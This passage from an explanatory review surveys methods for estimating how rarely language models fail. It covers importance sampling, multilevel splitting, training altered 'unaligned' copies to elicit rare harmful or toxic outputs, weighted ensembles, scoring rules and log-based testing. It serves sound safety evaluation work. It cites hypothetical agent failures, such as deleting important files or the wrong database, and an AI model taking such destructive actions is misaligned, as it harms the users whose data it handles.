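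In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error in estimating the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The average absolute error in the probability itself was also about 0.17, so these probabilities were large. The result is therefore weak evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

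The method assumes that the sample reaches the part of the tail where the line is straight. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including that phrase, and the results from the other queries may not reveal the problem. The hidden fault in the traffic example poses the same difficulty. The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

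### Random inputs to a model without randomness

If a model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), the only randomness is in its input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in three very small models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of input text, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of computer code, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model outputting a particular next token, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

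To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs, so few that plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. The reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of nearly 50% of the estimate.

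Two of the four methods used importance sampling, favoring tokens that made the target more likely. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One of these extrapolation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion combinations, but the estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

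Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Importance sampling can still fail if it never finds an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

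The experiments leave out much of what matters in deployment, where people don't choose each token independently and serious failures usually involve more than one token of output.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. She makes small random changes to these until she again has 1,000 inputs, all scoring at least as high as the lowest one she kept. She accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the inputs' relative probabilities under the original distribution. She then repeats the process, starting with the 100 highest-scoring of the new inputs.

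Each round reaches a region with one tenth of the previous region's probability. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs cause a failure after five rounds, her estimate is

0.1⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

If the inputs in each round were independent, 6,000 tests would give a standard error of about 23% of the rate. Plain sampling would need about 18 million tests to match that precision. The real error is larger because inputs made from the same survivor resemble each other. If the early rounds discard every input close to a particular kind of failure, later rounds may never find that failure.

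In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied this method to Wu and Hilton's test problems. They varied the model's activations rather than the text, because text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Their score was the target token's lead over the most likely other token. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition for all three models.

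The method samples activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so its estimates depend on how well that distribution fits. For hexadecimal text, the fitted distribution had the wrong tails, and some estimates were far too low.

Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate, from as few as 200 evaluations, how often models give extremely long or repetitive replies. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their program turns random numbers into prompts using the token list of a separate language model. This makes the distribution explicit and repeatable, but the estimated rates varied considerably depending on which separate model they used. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't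 estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

### Sampling rare responses from an altered copy

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* covers the opposite case, in which the prompt is fixed and the response varies. It uses importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered copy of the model. Training makes the rare event more common in the copy's responses but penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original. Both models give a probability for every token, so the method can calculate each response's weight exactly.

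The paper tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events consisted of a chosen token appearing somewhere in the response. The researchers could estimate the probability of such an event even if no response contained the token. They added up the model's probability of producing the token next at each step of an ordinary response, stopping when the token first appeared or the response ended. The average of these sums estimates the event's probability. For the rarest events, this gave reference values with standard errors of about 1%.

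For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 responses for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. For GPT-2 token events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

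The gains were smaller for more complicated events. One type of event required three chosen words to appear in a response in any order. For the rarest of these, which occurred in about four in a million responses, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling. When the three words appeared together in 0.66% of responses, plain sampling was about 150 times as efficient as the method, because training the copy took more computation than it saved. Errors were also generally larger for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2.

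Training the copy requires a signal that shows when the event is becoming more likely, before it occurs. For an assistant that might delete important files, this signal could be the probability of issuing any delete command. If the signal misses one way of failing, such as overwriting a file, the copy may rarely produce that failure. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

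Angell and colleagues also use an altered model for importance sampling, but they apply it to harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which is too few to verify probabilities much below one in 10,000.

### Giving more samples to promising partial responses

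Liu and colleagues propose Weighted Ensemble, a method that draws every token from the original model. It pauses partway through the responses and makes more copies of those that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

Suppose the model has written the beginnings of 100 stories, each representing 1% of the probability. Two seem likely to turn toxic and 98 don't. The method gives each group 50 of the 100 places, so it makes about 25 copies of each suspicious beginning and keeps a random selection of the others. Each suspicious copy now represents 2%/50 = 0.04% of the probability, and each of the others it keeps represents 98%/50 = 1.96%. The model then continues all 100 stories independently. If ten of the suspicious copies and none of the others turn toxic, the estimate is 10 × 0.04% = 0.4%.

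Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the beginnings, but poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.24-in-100,000 chance of producing a toxic story from a given opening. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. The best version of Weighted Ensemble, which grouped beginnings by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later, gave an estimate of zero in about 3% of runs.

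Measured by variance, however, this version was only about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, and a single run's standard error was still 1.6 times the true rate. The method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling when guided only by the toxicity score, and about a fifth as efficient with random grouping.

Averaged over all the runs, several versions came within 5% of the reference rate. That closeness is partly luck, because the reference rate is based on about 13 toxic stories among a million and has a standard error of 28%.

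Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests. The reference rates they report for Llama-3.1-8B range from 0.25% to 3.8%, so these tests don't show how the method would perform on one-in-a-million failures. For disinformation, where the rate was 2.6%, the estimates had a spread of 0.52 percentage points, while plain sampling with the same number of responses would have had a standard error of about 0.50 points.

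Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. After estimating the probability of very toxic stories, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories. At the lowest threshold, the versions of Weighted Ensemble guided by activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate, while two methods that had aimed their sampling at the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. A tester who expects to revise her definition of failure may therefore prefer Weighted Ensemble even if it needs more samples.

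### Scoring the estimates

How these methods compare depends on the rule used to score their errors. The table shows the penalties for three wrong estimates under four scoring rules, assuming the true rate is known.

| Scoring rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Error in orders of magnitude | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
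| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, α = 1.5 | About 3 | About 3 | Large but finite |

Squared relative error is a poor choice for safety because a method that always estimates zero scores better than one whose estimates are ten times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. To avoid infinite penalties, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester couldn't make that adjustment because she wouldn't know the true probabilities.

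Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to avoid this problem. For a true rate r and an estimate s, the penalty is

∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from r to s.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Increasing α raises the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu multiply the penalty by r^(α−2) to make events of different rarity comparable. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten then receives about the same penalty at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her honest estimate.

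The choice of α can change which method performs better. At α = 1.5, the splitting method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the other. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its estimates tended to be too high. Overestimates could be useful in a safety audit, but a developer choosing which of two failures to fix may waste effort on the less common one if its estimate is inflated.

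*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* instead reports an error bound, in orders of magnitude, that holds for 95% of estimates. An average of squared relative errors could mislead because a single estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801 to the total. If no such estimate occurs in the test runs, the method looks far more reliable than it is.

### Drawing tests from real user traffic

To turn any of these estimates into a failure rate for real use, testers also need to know how often each kind of request occurs. The most direct source is a log of past conversations. A developer can draw conversations from it at random, remove the old model's last reply from each, have the new model write a new one, and count the failures.

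OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation to estimate how often undesired behavior occurs in conversations like those in deployment. Eshra and colleagues note that it becomes imprecise when failures are sufficiently rare. For example, if a million randomly chosen conversations produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would still allow up to 7,500 failures daily.

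A log also records how people used an earlier model. If a new model can do more, users will bring it different tasks, and attackers will adapt their requests to its weaknesses. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or from a small trial release, but acknowledge both problems. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, so they may not make sense after the new model's replies. Replacing only the old model's last reply avoids this, but it can't show how a failure would develop over several turns.

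Testers can combine a log with the methods for rare responses, for example by drawing 1,000 logged requests, using importance sampling to estimate f(x) for each, and averaging the results. This reduces the error from the model's own randomness, so it would work well for assistant A. But it would probably miss assistant B's problem, because a sample of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of including one that makes B fail.

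Extrapolation could help if the dangerous requests are extreme versions of ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for individual requests to forecast average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't tested. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a model with 8 million parameters was to write unusual stories. They similarly propose using the method of Jones and colleagues to extend detailed estimates for a few prompts to many more.

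### What is missing for long agent tasks

An agent that edits files or uses websites may produce thousands of tokens and call dozens of tools in one task. The longest responses in the Iterative Unalignment tests were 50 tokens, and Wu and Hilton studied only the next token. Methods that work on such short outputs may not work on tasks hundreds of times longer.

Importance sampling has the same main difficulty here as in long simulated drives, with tokens in place of time steps. If the average squared weight again grows by 1% per token, it rises 1.6-fold over 50 tokens but more than 10⁴³-fold over 10,000. Altering the model only at critical moments would help, as it did for the simulated traffic, but someone first has to identify those moments. The tools don't add to the weights as long as they behave the same way for the original model and the altered copy.

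Computing time is another obstacle. Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 responses to train each altered copy for the token events. If each response were an hour-long agent task, running them one after another would take more than four years. Splitting and Weighted Ensemble have to continue a task several times from the same point. For an agent, this means copying the files, databases and browser sessions as well as the text, and a tester can't copy a live website.

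Replaying logged tasks has a similar problem. A recorded tool result is valid only until the new model makes a different call. After that, the tester needs a simulated environment to supply the results, so the measured failure rate depends partly on how realistic that environment is.

Researchers also lack realistic failures with known probabilities to check their estimates against. They can calculate how often a word appears in a short text, but nobody has an independent value for how often an agent deletes the wrong database. False alarms are a bigger problem than in Bloom's tests. If the true failure rate were one in a million, one false alarm per 10,000 safe tasks would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. A program can detect deleted files by comparing the folder before and after the task, but it still needs a rule for which deletions the user allowed.
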